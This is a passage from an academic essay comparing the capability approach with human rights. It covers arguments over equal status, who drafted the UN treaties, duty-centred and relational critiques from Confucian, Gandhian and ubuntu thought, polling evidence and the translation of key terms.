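Barclay defends the vote for all people with cognitive disabilities, partly because a law that publicly declares some people unfit to vote threatens their equal status. Some people with profound disabilities could not cast a vote whatever the law said, so repealing such a law would not give them the capability to vote. If Barclay is right, they would still gain from its repeal. Vorhaus agrees with her about the law but notes that she assumes without arguing that these people have equal status. Her reasoning about the bad effects of excluding people shows at most that governments should treat everyone as if they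 had equal status.

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns gives Barclay two answers in *Capabilities and human rights*. First, capability theorists may care about functionings as well as capabilities, and not being discriminated against is a functioning. A government can therefore aim at it directly, without offering anyone a choice. Second, a capability theory may include values that are not capabilities, such as Sen's process freedoms. *Recognising Capabilities* (Pearl 2025) does something similar by adding the philosopher Nancy Fraser's theory of recognition, which concerns whether people can participate on a par with others.

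Robeyns's first answer deals with the problem of choice, but it treats equal status as a condition that a government can produce in more or fewer people. Suppose a government discriminates against a small minority to placate a hostile majority that would otherwise have discriminated against several minorities. More people might then be free from discrimination, but members of the small minority could still say that their government had wronged them. To rule the policy out, Robeyns would need her second answer and a further principle about what governments may do to people. Philips (2025), in a chapter also called *Capabilities and human rights*, argues that the capability approach already leans this way, because its supporters insist that every human being matters. But that principle is not itself a capability.

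Robeyns would probably not object to this conclusion, since she says the notion of capabilities is clearly not sufficient for a theory of human rights. She and Barclay therefore disagree less about what the word "capability" can express than about how much a theorist may add to it and still call the result a capability theory.

Barclay's argument also supports human rights law more than it supports rights in general. She grants that most philosophical conceptions of human rights leave out equal respect too, although she considers the limitations of the capability approach more serious. *Human rights and equality* (Preda, 2025) argues that the connection between the two is weaker than it first seems, and that philosophers have not supported it with strong arguments. Someone who wants a government to treat her as an equal may therefore do better to cite the anti-discrimination rules in human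 rights treaties than any philosopher's theory of rights.

### Who wrote the treaties

Robeyns points out that human rights treaties came out of actual political processes, with many drafters from all over the world, whereas people associate the capability approach mainly with Sen and Nussbaum. She says that one thinker's capability theory of human rights "can never have the political leverage" of the existing framework. She also asks why activists who already use human rights effectively should spend time learning another vocabulary.

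Robeyns thinks it is unfair to associate the capability approach with only Sen and Nussbaum. In *Capabilitarianism* (2016), she criticises Nussbaum for reducing the approach to two strands and ignoring other important work. The approach also has institutions, such as the Human Development and Capability Association, which works on both its theory and its practical use (Nussbaum 2007). But no group of states has negotiated a list of capabilities and agreed to be bound by it.

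The claim that the drafters came from all over the world needs testing, especially for the Universal Declaration, which delegates wrote between 1946 and 1948. The United Nations then had 58 members. According to Columbia University's *Preamble section 7*, 21 were in the Americas, 16 in Europe, 14 in Asia, three in the South Sea Islands and only four in Africa, including South Africa, which abstained in the final vote. As *Seventy Five Years of the UDHR* points out, none of the drafting committee's eight members was from Africa or South Asia. China had a seat, but its delegate, P. C. Chang, represented Chiang Kai-shek's government, which lost power on the mainland in 1949.

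When delegates drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, most Africans and many Asians still lived under European rule, so only the governments that ruled them could speak for them. This affected the text, according to Columbia University. The early drafts did not mention colonies. When the Soviet Union proposed naming the "trust and non-self-governing territories", the British delegate objected, and his French colleague rejected the suggestion that people in the colonies did not already enjoy essential rights on an equal footing. The delegates settled on an Egyptian phrase about "territories under their jurisdiction". Adamantia Pollis and Peter Schwab conclude that the West dominated the founding of the United Nations and that claims of universality contradict the history.

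Yet delegates from outside the West changed the text a good deal. The political scientist Susan Waltz reports in openDemocracy's *How human rights went global* that delegates from India, the Dominican Republic and Denmark got "all men" changed to "all human beings". When someone suggested that the article on torture allow for cultural practices, the Philippine delegate argued that culture could not excuse torture. Pakistan's delegate opposed replacing "full age" with "legal marriageable age" in the article on marriage because she wanted to prevent child marriage, and the committee kept "full age". Delegates from 56 states went through the draft article by article and considered more than 150 amendments.

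*The Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, a history of the declaration's politics and provisions, says that the drafting did not draw on every part of the world, but that Western, Soviet, Islamic, Latin American and Confucian ideas all influenced the debates. De Baets (2026) similarly calls the declaration a work of collective authorship and says that its view of the past was that of a majority of the participating states. This authorship is broad compared with that of one philosopher's list of capabilities, though it still leaves out most of a continent.

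Later events partly make up for this. On Rorotoko, a site where authors present their books, the historian Roland Burke describes a dispute in October 1950 over a draft human rights treaty. Countries that wanted to keep their colonies cited cultural difference as a reason to weaken the principle that rights are universal. Delegates from Iraq, Egypt and India opposed them and won. In the 1960s former colonies largely controlled the United Nations' work on human rights, and diplomats from Ghana and the Philippines championed the 1965 convention against racial discrimination. Many more states had joined the United Nations by the time its General Assembly approved the two covenants in 1966, and Waltz notes that the vote was unanimous.

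The authorship argument is therefore stronger for the covenants than for the declaration, since many newly independent states could take part in the later negotiations. A state that ratified a covenant decades later agreed to the text without helping to write it, and its government may not have asked its people. Burke describes how a wave of post-colonial dictatorships turned against universal rights, and concedes that one might question the sincerity of some early champions, given what their governments did later. Still, a government that has ratified a covenant can't easily dismiss it as entirely other people's work.

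The argument from authorship also supports the treaties more than it supports the word "rights". If delegates from 193 states spent eighteen years negotiating a covenant on capabilities, it would have at least as good a claim to broad authorship as the covenants of 1966. It would be quicker to take the capabilities from the treaties, as the British researcher Polly Vizard does. Her article *Specifying and justifying a basic capability set* uses international human rights standards to derive both a list of capabilities and the duties of governments and international organisations. She and her colleague Tania Burchardt also drew on both traditions to create the monitoring framework that Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission uses. A list of this kind is less open to Sen's complaint about theorists who choose capabilities without public discussion, because governments have already argued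 over its sources, but it also omits whatever those governments left out.

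## Objections to both vocabularies from duty-centred and relational traditions

A treaty with many authors can still rest on a view of human life that some of its readers reject. Several philosophers, most drawing on Confucian, Indian or African traditions, object that talk of rights begins with a single person and what others must do for her, when it should begin with her duties or her relationships. If they are right, the same objection may apply to capabilities, because a capability also belongs to a single person.

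### Gandhi's letter

In 1947, before the Universal Declaration existed, UNESCO asked thinkers and public figures in many countries for their views on human rights. Gandhi replied in May in a letter to its director-general, Julian Huxley. He said he had learnt from his illiterate mother that "all rights to be deserved and preserved came from duty well done". Even the right to live, he wrote, comes to us only when we do our duty as citizens of the world. He proposed to match every right with a duty that must come first, and he dismissed any other right as "a usurpation hardly worth fighting for".

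Gandhi tied a person's rights to that person's own duties, so someone who neglects those duties would seem to have nothing to claim. This differs from the familiar point that one person's right implies another person's duty, as when an employee has a claim to her wages and her employer has a duty to pay them. Taken literally, Gandhi's view rules out human rights as people usually understand them, since an infant has no duties to perform first. It also lets a ruler easily silence a critic by calling her a bad citizen.

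Gandhi would have hated that use of his letter. He had spent decades leading Indians in disobedience to British rule, and he thought people had a duty to resist unjust laws. But a great deal then depends on who decides what the duties are, which he leaves open in the letter. A weaker and more plausible reading is that rights last only in a society where most people do their duty. The Universal Declaration is compatible with this reading. Under Article 29, everyone has duties to the community, but no one's rights are conditional on performing them.

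### Rosemont on roles

In *Why Take Rights Seriously?* (1988), the American philosopher Henry Rosemont, who translated several Confucian classics, argued instead that the individual whom theories of rights describe does not exist. For the early Confucians, he wrote, "I am the totality of roles I live in relation to specific others". On this view, a man is a son, a husband, a father, a teacher and a neighbour, and there is no free individual beneath these roles who chose them and could have chosen otherwise.

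Rosemont thought the fiction of the autonomous individual did harm. In *Against Individualism* (2015), he argued that I can respect your civil and political rights simply by ignoring you. If I do not silence you or stop you praying, I have met my obligations under these rights, even if you are hungry. He directed much of this criticism at the United States, where he thought the emphasis on personal liberty made poverty easier to tolerate. The criticism is unfair to human rights law, since the treaties also cover food and health and require states to provide courts and remedies, but it more accurately describes how some people who care about rights treat their neighbours.

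Rosemont's view that persons are the sum of their roles is harder to assess. A young wife's husband's family might work her from dawn and let her eat only after everyone else. If she is the sum of her roles, and the family treats her as it thinks a daughter-in-law should be treated, it is hard to identify a person whom the family wrongs. Rosemont could answer that the family is filling its own roles badly, and the Confucian texts do expect people to object to bad conduct. The *Classic of Family Reverence*, which he translated with Roger Ames, tells a son to remonstrate with a father who does wrong. But the son's duty to speak doesn't imply that the father has to stop.

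### Ihara on teams and dance

Feinberg argued that people without rights could not stand up for themselves or respect themselves. Craig Ihara answers him in *Are Individual Rights Necessary?* (2004), using sports teams and dance. Team members have demanding responsibilities and criticise one another freely, but they rarely mention rights. If a basketball player keeps the ball when he should pass to a teammate under the basket, she can tell him that he played badly and let everyone down, but it would be odd for her to say that he violated her right to the ball. Similarly, a dancer whose partner misses a catch can be angry that he failed to do his part. Ihara thinks a Confucian society could work like this, and that its members could get their sense of dignity from their place in it.

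Ihara does seem to have found serious duties between people, with real grounds for complaint, that do not work like debts. In Feinberg's example of a debt, Jones can release Smith from paying him the five dollars, but the dancer cannot on her own release her partner from catching her, because the choreography calls for the catch and the whole company depends on it. She may still have a right without using the word, since she is the one who hits the floor and her complaint seems different from the audience's.

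It is less clear how far the examples extend. Dancers have usually chosen to join the company, agree about what they are trying to do, and can leave. Citizens mostly did not choose their state, they disagree about what it is for, and many could not leave if they wanted to. Members of a minority that never gets a hearing may have nowhere to go, whereas a player who never gets the ball can look for another team.

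### Chan's fallback

In *A Confucian Perspective on Human Rights for Contemporary China* (1999), the Hong Kong political theorist Joseph Chan bases his Confucian case for rights on their role as a fallback when relationships fail. A husband and wife who get on well do not think about their rights against each other, and the marriage would probably suffer if they did. But if the husband starts to beat his wife, she can no longer rely on his affection or his idea of what a husband should be, and she needs protection that does not depend on his goodwill.

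Chan's position fits a well-known remark in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius. Confucius says that he can judge a lawsuit as well as anyone, but that it would be better if there were no lawsuits, though he doesn't propose to close the courts. Chan also disagrees with Feinberg about why rights matter. In *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), he denies that human dignity depends on having rights, and values them because they protect people's interests when people fail to act virtuously.

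A fallback is useful only if it exists before the relationship fails and people can use it without disgrace. Where relatives regard calling the police as a betrayal, a wife may wait too long to do so, so Chan's proposal requires some change in custom as well as in law. Rights are also needed more often than the word "fallback" suggests, because there may never have been a caring relationship between a prisoner and his jailer, or between a farmer and a ministry that wants her land. Much of human rights law concerns people in this position.

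### Who speaks for a tradition

Rosemont, Ihara and Chan all draw on Confucian ideas but reach different conclusions about rights, so it would be rash to attribute a single view to Confucianism. Sen made the same point about Asia in general in a 1997 lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values*, answering politicians such as Lee Kuan Yew, the first prime minister of Singapore, who contrasted an Asian concern for order with Western liberty. More than half of the world's people live in Asia, and Sen found no set of values that they all share and that sets them apart from everyone else. He quoted the passage in the *Analects* where the disciple Zilu asks how to serve a prince and Confucius tells him to speak the truth even if it gives offence. Sen also doubted that Confucius was any more authoritarian than Plato or Augustine.

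If traditions contain this much disagreement, a dissident can find support in her own, and her government cannot show that she is an agent of the West just by pointing to her dissent. This seems to me the right reply to the governments, even if Western thinkers such as John Stuart Mill have also influenced her. It is a weak reply to Rosemont, because he never said that Confucians must be obedient, and the advice to Zilu gives a minister a duty to speak without giving a subject a claim to be heard.

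Dissidents also disagree with one another. In *Who Secures Women's Capabilities in Martha Nussbaum's Quest for Social Justice?*, Basu describes how Indian feminists stopped demanding one secular family law for all religious communities. The Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party, had taken up the same demand, and the feminists did not want to make Muslim women choose between their community and their interests as women. Nussbaum would also keep the religious codes, provided that women can leave them for a full secular code. A Muslim woman might want to change her community's rules on divorce and still not want its political opponents to abolish them. She does not match the government's description of a dissident, but she is not a contented member of a traditional society either.

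### Whether capabilities are individualist

Critics have brought the same charge of individualism against the capability approach. In 2002 the development scholars Séverine Deneulin and Frances Stewart wrote that the approach leads to a belief in "autonomous individuals whose choices are somehow independent of the society in which they live". In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Robeyns (2017) replies that such critics tend to confuse ethical individualism with the belief that people are self-sufficient. Ethical individualism is the view that individual persons, not groups, are the ultimate units of moral concern. Someone can hold this view and still think that people depend on one another for nearly everything. The belief in self-sufficiency is a false claim about what human beings are like. Robeyns holds that every capability theory must accept ethical individualism but need not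 accept that people are self-sufficient.

If everyone else in a family is doing well, we may assume that the daughter-in-law is too, unless something makes us ask about her in particular. A whole region can be overlooked in the same way. Alan García, a former president of Peru, argued that 400,000 people who opposed mining projects had no right to undermine the good of 28 million Peruvians. Deneulin (2021), in *Human Development and the Catholic Social Tradition*, uses this example to explain why she insists on ethical individualism, the view that the life of each person has to count.

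By then Deneulin had come to defend Sen, whose view of human beings she now calls relational. She reports his comment that it is a "folly" to separate an individual from the social connections that made her who she is. She blames some of the misunderstanding on the name "ethical individualism", and Robeyns also recommends saying "each person as an end" where possible, because many people take "individualism" to mean something like egoism.

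Some theorists want to speak of collective capabilities, since nobody can have a friendship or hold an assembly alone. Deneulin has doubts about this, arguing that a capability involves choosing and that relationships do not choose, although people choose within them. In one of her examples, an 80-year-old who is staying at home because of Covid-19 needs a neighbour to do her shopping. In another, an extractive industry has contaminated a farmer's land in the Amazon, and he needs many people to act together to regulate the industry. That gives some reason to call his capability to eat a collective one, but he is still the one who eats or goes hungry.

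This answers Deneulin and Stewart's original complaint, but only part of Rosemont's. A capability theorist can accept that the young wife is a daughter, a wife and a neighbour, and ask how she is doing in those roles, but cannot accept that the family's good may simply override her own. For Robeyns, a theory that uses capabilities but does not treat each person as an end is at best a hybrid of capability theory and communitarianism. She also leaves open whether the capability approach is fully compatible with indigenous world views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Krushil Watene argues that the approach in its present form cannot capture the physical and spiritual relation to nature that many Māori have. Someone who thinks that a river matters for its own sake disagrees with ethical individualism, and clarification will not remove that disagreement.

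This disagreement also exists within the West. Like Sen, the Catholic social tradition, as Deneulin presents it, treats each person as an end, but it pays more attention than he does to the quality of people's relationships with each other and with nature.

### Ubuntu and the ability to give

In 2007 several hundred people met in South Africa to discuss ubuntu, a southern African word for humanness. An elder who attended told an interviewer that she detested being poor because she could not share with others. Hoffmann and Metz (2017), in *What Can the Capabilities Approach Learn from an Ubuntu Ethic?*, build a theory on her remark. They start from the saying that a person is a person through other persons and read it as a moral ideal, on which people become more fully human by caring for others and sharing a way of life with them. On this view, freedom is largely the ability to relate to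 other people in the right way, so it depends on them.

Earlier writers had noticed that some capabilities depend on other people. Hoffmann and Metz cite the case of a Dalit woman in India, from one of the lowest castes, who may legally draw water from the village well but risks persecution from higher castes if she does. Whether she can use the well may depend on whether other Dalits go with her. Here relationships are a means to something she wants for herself. Hoffmann and Metz make the bolder claim that every important capability is partly an ability to care for others or live in fellowship with them, and that this is part of what makes it valuable.

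Hoffmann and Metz test the claim on access to water, which seems an unpromising case because a person needs water even when she is alone. Parents without a supply go thirsty and also have to watch their children go thirsty. If they queue for hours at a tap that serves several hundred people, they lose time in which they could have told the children stories or helped with homework. Hoffmann and Metz accept that water also has a value apart from relationships, but they argue, surely rightly, that a survey of litres per head would miss a good part of what the parents have lost.

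It is bad for people to lack water even when their state cannot afford pipes. But if the state can afford them and does not bother, Hoffmann and Metz say, it also treats the people without water as separate and inferior, which is an injustice. They extend the duty to help beyond the state to anyone who can do some good without too great a sacrifice.

I find Hoffmann and Metz's account of ill-gotten capabilities less convincing. Many large white-owned farms in South Africa have plenty of water because the apartheid state diverted it from the "homelands" to which it confined black South Africans. Hoffmann and Metz say the owners' capability is "marred" and that they do not have it in full. They would have researchers lower the scores of privileged groups that consistently do better. But a farmer can irrigate his fields just as well with water that somebody else should have had. If researchers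 lower his score, the gap between him and the people in the former homelands will look smaller than it is. It would be better to record his capability in full and add that he has no right to all of it. That brings back the idea of a claim, but Hoffmann and Metz might not object, because they think ubuntu can explain human rights. They describe human rights violations as extremely unfriendly ways of treating people.

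This version of ubuntu stays fairly close to ethical individualism. It gives individuals dignity because of their capacity for fellowship, and it puts the highest value on relationships between them, not on the group. Other versions are further from individualism. Hoffmann and Metz mention the Nigerian political scientist Claude Ake as a source for the view that only groups have basic rights and that individual human rights suit only Western societies. They reject that view, and they make no claim about how many Africans share their own.

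Ogonegbu and Ogelenya (2025) continue this African critique in *Reframing Development*. They present African communal ethics as both a corrective and a complement to the capability approach, which they think gives too little weight to mutual responsibility, solidarity and harmony. Much of this is compatible with what Sen and Robeyns already say, but harmony is harder to reconcile, because families and villages often ask the person with the grievance to preserve it. Another complaint concerns trade. An African government may adopt an excellent list of capabilities but be unable to pay for them while foreign demand sets the price of its minerals. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has similarly objected that Sen overemphasises national governments and neglects global trade rules. Robeyns replies that this is a criticism of what capability theorists have chosen to study, and that the approach allows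 them to study trade.

### Testing the bypass claim

Nussbaum claimed in her Carnegie Council article that the language of capabilities lets people bypass the debate over whether rights are Western. Whether it succeeds depends on what the listener objects to.

Anyone who objects to what human rights protect will find the same protections in the language of capabilities. Nussbaum's list includes protection for free speech, property rights on equal terms with others, and non-discrimination on grounds such as sex, caste and religion. An official who wants to keep newspapers under licence, and who calls free speech a Western idea, will see that a diplomat who asks for the "capability to speak freely" wants the same thing. A landowner who thinks that only sons should inherit will object to Nussbaum's list as much as to human rights treaties. Nussbaum acknowledges the overlap, writing in a passage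 that Basu quotes that capabilities cover the terrain of both civil and political rights and economic and social ones.

Advocates of capabilities could avoid a dispute over which ones to list by talking only about what people are able to do and be, but a government might then write its own list, with clinics, schools and clean water and no newspapers. Robeyns points out that a capability theory can be much less liberal than Sen's or Nussbaum's, and D'Amato (2017) deliberately develops such a theory in *Human Capabilities and Collectivist Justice*. He argues that development workers should help communities get whatever capabilities they collectively choose, which need not include equal freedoms or be chosen democratically. He thinks supporters of the usual liberal version have greatly overstated its appeal across cultures, though he accepts that almost everyone shares the basic liberal-democratic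 values in some form.

Robeyns requires a capability theory to treat each person as an end, but this does not secure a free press. An official may care sincerely about the health and schooling of each citizen and still want to decide what they read. One of the less liberal theories that Robeyns describes puts protecting the vulnerable ahead of people's freedom to run their own lives. If a diplomat seeking the official's agreement specifies the capabilities, the dispute over press freedom returns. If she leaves them unspecified, his agreement commits him to very little.

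The word "right" does not guarantee any particular content either. Nozick's short list of rights, centred on property, would let a government ignore most of the covenant on economic and social rights. But the diplomat can cite a rights treaty that the official's own government may have ratified, whereas no states have agreed on a list of capabilities.

Other critics object more to who makes universal claims than to what the claims say. Basu, following the political theorist Pratap Bhanu Mehta, notes that such claims have been part of imperialism, and that this history has made people suspicious of them whatever their philosophical merits. She gives the example of feminists who remember the United States government using feminist arguments to justify its policy towards Afghanistan. These feminists would probably not have trusted the government more if it had spoken of Afghan women's capabilities.

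Capability language is more likely than rights language to appeal to people who, like Rosemont and Ihara, dislike the adversarial side of rights. Saying "every widow should be able to keep farming her land" does not set her against her brother-in-law as "she has a right to the land" does. It also implies that her neighbours should do more than leave her alone, which meets Rosemont's worry about rights that we can respect by ignoring people. These critics would welcome Nussbaum's theory less, because she treats the capabilities on her list as fundamental entitlements, which the widow can hold against someone.

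Talking about capabilities instead of rights should work best with a listener who already accepts what a rights claim demands and dislikes only the word "rights". A village head might believe that widows should keep their land but associate "rights" with foreigners who lecture him. Talking to him about what widows are able to do could avoid a pointless argument. Surveys and fieldwork are needed to find out how common such people are.

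None of this refutes Nussbaum's view that many human rights are rights to capabilities. But it counts against the idea that changing the vocabulary avoids the dispute about Western values, except where the dispute was only about a word. Even in the village head's case, the change may have a drawback. He has agreed that the widow should be able to farm, but if her brother-in-law takes the field, she will want the village head to agree that it is hers.

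## Evidence on how each vocabulary is received and translated

Nussbaum's claim that capability language avoids the debate over Western ideas implies that people who resist "rights" should resist "capabilities" less. The village head who dislikes only the word "rights" would fit this prediction, but he is hypothetical. Pollsters have asked tens of thousands of people what they think of human rights, and anthropologists have followed activists as they put the idea into local terms. There is much less evidence about capabilities, partly because few people outside universities and development agencies use the word in Sen's sense.

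### Who hears the words "human rights"

Between 2012 and 2014, the political scientist James Ron and his colleagues Shannon Golden, David Crow and Archana Pandya polled people in Mexico, Morocco, India and Nigeria about human rights and the groups that promote them. In *Taking Root* (2017), they conclude that most people broadly support human rights and trust local rights groups. The samples, reported in OpenGlobalRights' *Data-driven optimism for global rights activists*, were 2,400 adults from across Mexico, 1,100 in and around Rabat and Casablanca, 1,680 in and around Mumbai, and 1,000 in and around Lagos.

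Survey respondents rated how strongly they associated a series of phrases with human rights, from 1 (weakest) to 7 (strongest). They associated favourable phrases, such as "protecting people from torture and murder", with human rights far more strongly than hostile ones, such as "protecting criminals". "Promoting United States interests" and "promoting foreign values and ideas" averaged 3.6, a little below the midpoint of 4. On a separate 0-to-1 trust scale, local rights groups averaged 0.52, compared with 0.32 for politicians and 0.65 for religious institutions.

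The team takes the 3.6 average as a sign that few people see human rights as a foreign project. That is a little generous, because the average would have been almost the same, 3.5, if half the respondents had answered 1 and half had answered 6, leaving half the public deeply suspicious. The researchers also chose countries with active rights groups and enough political freedom for people to answer honestly. This was sensible and safer for everyone involved, but it leaves out the places where governments attack human rights most fiercely.

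In OpenGlobalRights' *The struggle for a truly grassroots human rights movement*, the same researchers report how often people heard the phrase "human rights", this time including Colombia but not Nigeria.

| Group | Regularly hear "human rights" | Have met a human rights worker |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican elites | 90% | 86% |
| Mexican public | about 40% | 11% |
| Colombian public | 49% | 18% |
| Rabat, Casablanca and surroundings | 54% | 7% |
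| Mumbai and surroundings | 20% | 1% |

The Mexican elites were business executives, elected officials, senior civil servants, journalists and academics. In all four countries, people with more education heard the phrase more often. Indigenous people in Mexico and Colombia heard it less often than others, as did Muslims in Mumbai. Buddhists in Mumbai heard it more often than the Hindu majority, perhaps because many Dalits there have converted to Buddhism.

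The low figure for Mumbai may be partly due to the phrase the pollsters used. They asked about *mānava adhikāra* in Hindi and *mānavī adhikāra* in Marathi, and *adhikāra* is a rather formal word from Sanskrit. Marathi speakers also say *mānavī hakka*, using an everyday word from Arabic for what a person is owed. A tenant who argues with her landlord about her *hakka* might truthfully tell a pollster that she hardly ever hears about *mānavī adhikāra*.

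Humanity's *Human rights are superficial* took the gap between elites and everyone else as confirmation that human rights movements in these countries are so far superficial. openDemocracy's *Speaking with an elite accent* argued that rights groups can win reforms by persuading elites, without much public support. Both could be true. A lawyer needs the judge to know the vocabulary more than she needs her neighbours to, but neighbours who have never heard of human rights are unlikely to bring her a case.

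*Who Trusts Local Human Rights Organizations* reports that, in samples from Mexico, Morocco, India and Colombia, people who know more about human rights tend to place more trust in the groups that promote them. People who are sceptical of state institutions also trust these groups more. The study found no strong or consistent evidence that foreign funding or social class made a difference. Familiarity may not produce the trust, however, since people who already like rights groups probably pay more attention to them. Frey (2014) argues in *Doing Orwell proud* that familiarity with "human rights" can do more harm than good when a government takes over the term for its slogans, citing Mexico as an example. Some of the 40 per cent of Mexicans who regularly hear the phrase may hear it from the officials whom rights groups accuse.

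### Agreement alongside suspicion

Later surveys cover more countries in less depth. In 2018 the polling company Ipsos interviewed 23,249 people online in 28 countries. Human Rights Watch (2018), which analysed the data but did not commission the survey, reports that 73 per cent agreed that people are born with human rights and 14 per cent disagreed.

Agreement with human rights was 92 per cent in Turkey, 87 per cent in South Korea and 85 per cent in China, but only 56 per cent in Japan and 48 per cent in Belgium. In Malaysia, where Mahathir Mohamad had used the idea of "Asian values" to challenge universal rights, it was 77 per cent. If acceptance depended on how Western a country was, Belgium would be near the top and China near the bottom.

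The Chinese figure needs some care because Ipsos's sample there was richer, more urban and better educated than the population, and not everyone in China will speak freely to a pollster. Those who agreed may also have been thinking of their government's account of human rights, which puts subsistence and development first. Still, it would be hard to conclude from these numbers that the phrase itself repels people outside the West.

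Open Society Foundations' *Open Society Barometer* (2023) describes a survey of 36,344 people in 30 countries. On average, 71 per cent agreed that "human rights reflect values that I believe in", and 9 per cent disagreed. Agreement was 86 per cent in Nigeria, 85 per cent in Kenya and 82 per cent in Bangladesh. It was lowest in Japan, at 34 per cent. But 42 per cent of respondents agreed that Western countries use human rights to punish developing countries. The figure was 61 per cent in Pakistan and 76 per cent in Bangladesh.

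Among the Bangladeshis in the sample, 82 per cent agreed with one statement and 76 per cent with the other, so at least 58 per cent agreed with both (82 + 76 − 100 = 58), assuming that everyone answered both questions. Most of them therefore thought of human rights as their own values and also thought that Western governments use them as a weapon. They do not need a new word to accept the content, and a new word would do little about their suspicion, which concerns the governments that use it. On this evidence they are closer to the feminists who distrusted American talk of women's rights in Afghanistan than to the village head.

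Both of these organisations promote human rights, and people can easily agree with the statements they report without giving anything up. Support is weaker on harder questions. In the 2018 survey, 36 per cent of respondents, and 61 per cent in Brazil, said that only criminals and terrorists benefit from human rights. Ipsos' *Global attitudes to human rights* (2019), which covers about 17,000 interviews in 24 countries, reports that only 38 per cent thought their country should never break international human rights law. Another 21 per cent would allow it in extreme circumstances, and 22 per cent thought the law should be one factor among others.

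When people choose among rights, many pick the ones most like Sen's examples. In the 2023 survey, 41 per cent picked economic and social rights, such as those to food, housing and schooling, as the ones that mattered most in their own lives. Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Human Rights Organizations* (2017) found that most people in India, Indonesia, Kenya and Mexico wanted human rights organisations to put helping the poor first. This suggests that much of what capability theorists care about would be popular in these countries, but it is not evidence for their vocabulary, because the questions were about human rights.

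### What activists keep and what they change

A poll can show whether a woman recognises the phrase "human rights", but not how she would use it if her husband hit her. Anthropologists have studied such uses by watching activists adapt international norms to local words, stories and institutions, a process they call vernacularization. *Vernacularization on the Ground* (2009), by Peggy Levitt and Sally Engle Merry, combines fieldwork on women's organisations in Lima, Beijing, New York and Baroda, a city in western India.

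One of the organisations in Lima worked in a poor district and connected women's rights with Catholic liberation theology, which was already familiar there. Activists in Baroda used plays and songs, and helped run *nari adalats*, informal women's courts that deal with violence and marriage disputes without lawyers. In Beijing, organisations offered counselling and legal advice. They could appeal to the Communist state's long-standing promise of equality between men and women, which was safer than invoking a foreign treaty against the government.

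In each city the activists changed the stories they told and the authorities they appealed to, and they often left out the words "human rights" when they talked to the women they were helping. They tried to keep the idea that a woman is entitled not to be beaten and that her family cannot treat the violence as its private business. The term was still useful with foreign donors and allies, who recognised it. An organisation might therefore speak of human rights in a grant application and of a family's responsibilities in the family's home, and mean much the same thing by both.

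The language of human rights was somewhat foreign to activists in New York, although critics usually regard America as one of its exporters. It was foreign because Americans had long had their own language of civil rights and the United States has never ratified the United Nations convention on discrimination against women. Merry, Levitt and colleagues found in *Law From Below* that human rights nonetheless gave grassroots activists useful political resources, in a diffuse way and far from the formal system of human rights law.

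Levitt and Merry also observe that people take up an idea more readily when activists make it fit what they already believe, but that an idea that fits too well no longer challenges those beliefs. Suppose a women's court persuades a man to stop beating his wife by telling him that he is disgracing his family. She is safer, but he may still think that her safety depends on his family's honour. If the activists insist that she has a right not to be beaten whatever his family thinks, he may simply walk out. Capability language would face the same dilemma, because wording that people accept without objection may not challenge their beliefs either.

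Local grievances are also translated into the language of rights. Until 1994, custom in Hong Kong's rural New Territories kept most women from inheriting land. In *The Female Inheritance Movement in Hong Kong* (2005), a study of the campaign to change this, Merry and Rachel Stern found that the village women at first described their trouble as a family matter in which brothers or uncles had treated them badly. Activists and politicians helped them present it as sex discrimination and a violation of human rights, and the legislature changed the law. Some of the women may have continued to see it mainly as mistreatment by their relatives, because they could use the language of rights in front of legislators without giving up their own account.

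Local adaptation does not always favour the people a norm was meant to protect. *The Paradox of Vernacularization* (2011) traces how international norms about trafficking and women's human rights became anti-prostitution policies in South Korea and helped people restate ideas about authentic national culture and Korean womanhood. A norm restricting what others may do to women became partly a view of what Korean women should be like. Judged only by how widely Koreans adopted it, the norm would count as a success.

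### Words for "rights" and "capability"

The Chinese word for rights, *quanli*, comes from the American missionary W. A. P. Martin's 1864 translation of a textbook of international law. It joins a character for power with one for profit or benefit. In classical Chinese the pair had meant something like "power and profit", and moralists disapproved of people who pursued either. Martin later admitted that the word might look strange, and explained that he also used it to mean what an ordinary person is properly due. Japanese writers adopted the same characters, pronounced *kenri*. Some, including the educator Fukuzawa Yukichi, wrote the second syllable with a character meaning reason or principle, but the version with "profit" became standard.

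Arabic already had a word, *ḥaqq*, that expresses a claim-right rather well. It means both truth and what is due to someone, and Islamic jurists had long distinguished the claims of God from the claims of human beings. However, a religious listener may take the claim to come from God's law, whereas a human right is usually defined as one that a person has simply by being human.

| English | Language | Usual word | What it gained | What it lost or risks |
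|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Chinese | *quanli* (權利) | The sense of a power that a person may properly use | The link with what is right or just |
| Rights | Japanese | *kenri* (権利) | A legal term that readers of Chinese could recognise | The same link, which the spelling with "reason" would have kept |
| Rights | Arabic | *ḥaqq*, plural *ḥuqūq* | The sense of something true and owed | May suggest that the claim depends on religious law |
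| Capability | Chinese | *kexing nengli* (可行能力), "feasible ability" | A hint that circumstances must allow the act | Sounds technical, and the noun still means ability |
| Capability | Japanese | *senzai nōryoku* (潜在能力), "latent ability" | Covers what a person could do but does not | Easily taken to mean hidden talent |
| Capability | French | *capabilité* or *capacité* | *Capabilité* is a distinct term for Sen's idea | *Capabilité* is unfamiliar, and *capacité* can mean mere capacity |
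| Capability | German | *Befähigung* or *Verwirklichungschancen* | *Befähigung* suggests that others enable a person | *Befähigung* can sound like job training, and *Verwirklichungschancen* ("chances of realisation") plays down personal ability |

Several of the words for "capability" tend to suggest a person's inner abilities. A polling station 200 kilometres away limits what a woman can do without reducing her talents, so a Japanese reader who understands *senzai nōryoku* as hidden talent might miss the problem. *Befähigung* (Bonvin, 2020), an entry in a dictionary of Swiss social policy, addresses this by explaining at some length that a capability requires money and suitable surroundings as well as skills. It notes that training someone for a job is of no use if nobody will hire her.

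Robeyns had similar trouble in Dutch. Robeyns (2008), *Agency*, is a blog post on translating Sen's terms. One reader suggested *vaardigheid*, but another objected that it means skill. Robeyns thought every Dutch version she had seen lost part of the meaning, so she used the English word and pronounced it as if it were Dutch. A Hebrew speaker in the same discussion was quite happy with *mesugaluiot*. Other readers doubted whether a missing noun mattered much, since speakers can usually use several words where another language has one. Robeyns explained capabilities in a single sentence about genuine opportunities, inner capacities and outside constraints, and that sentence doesn't look especially hard to put into Dutch.

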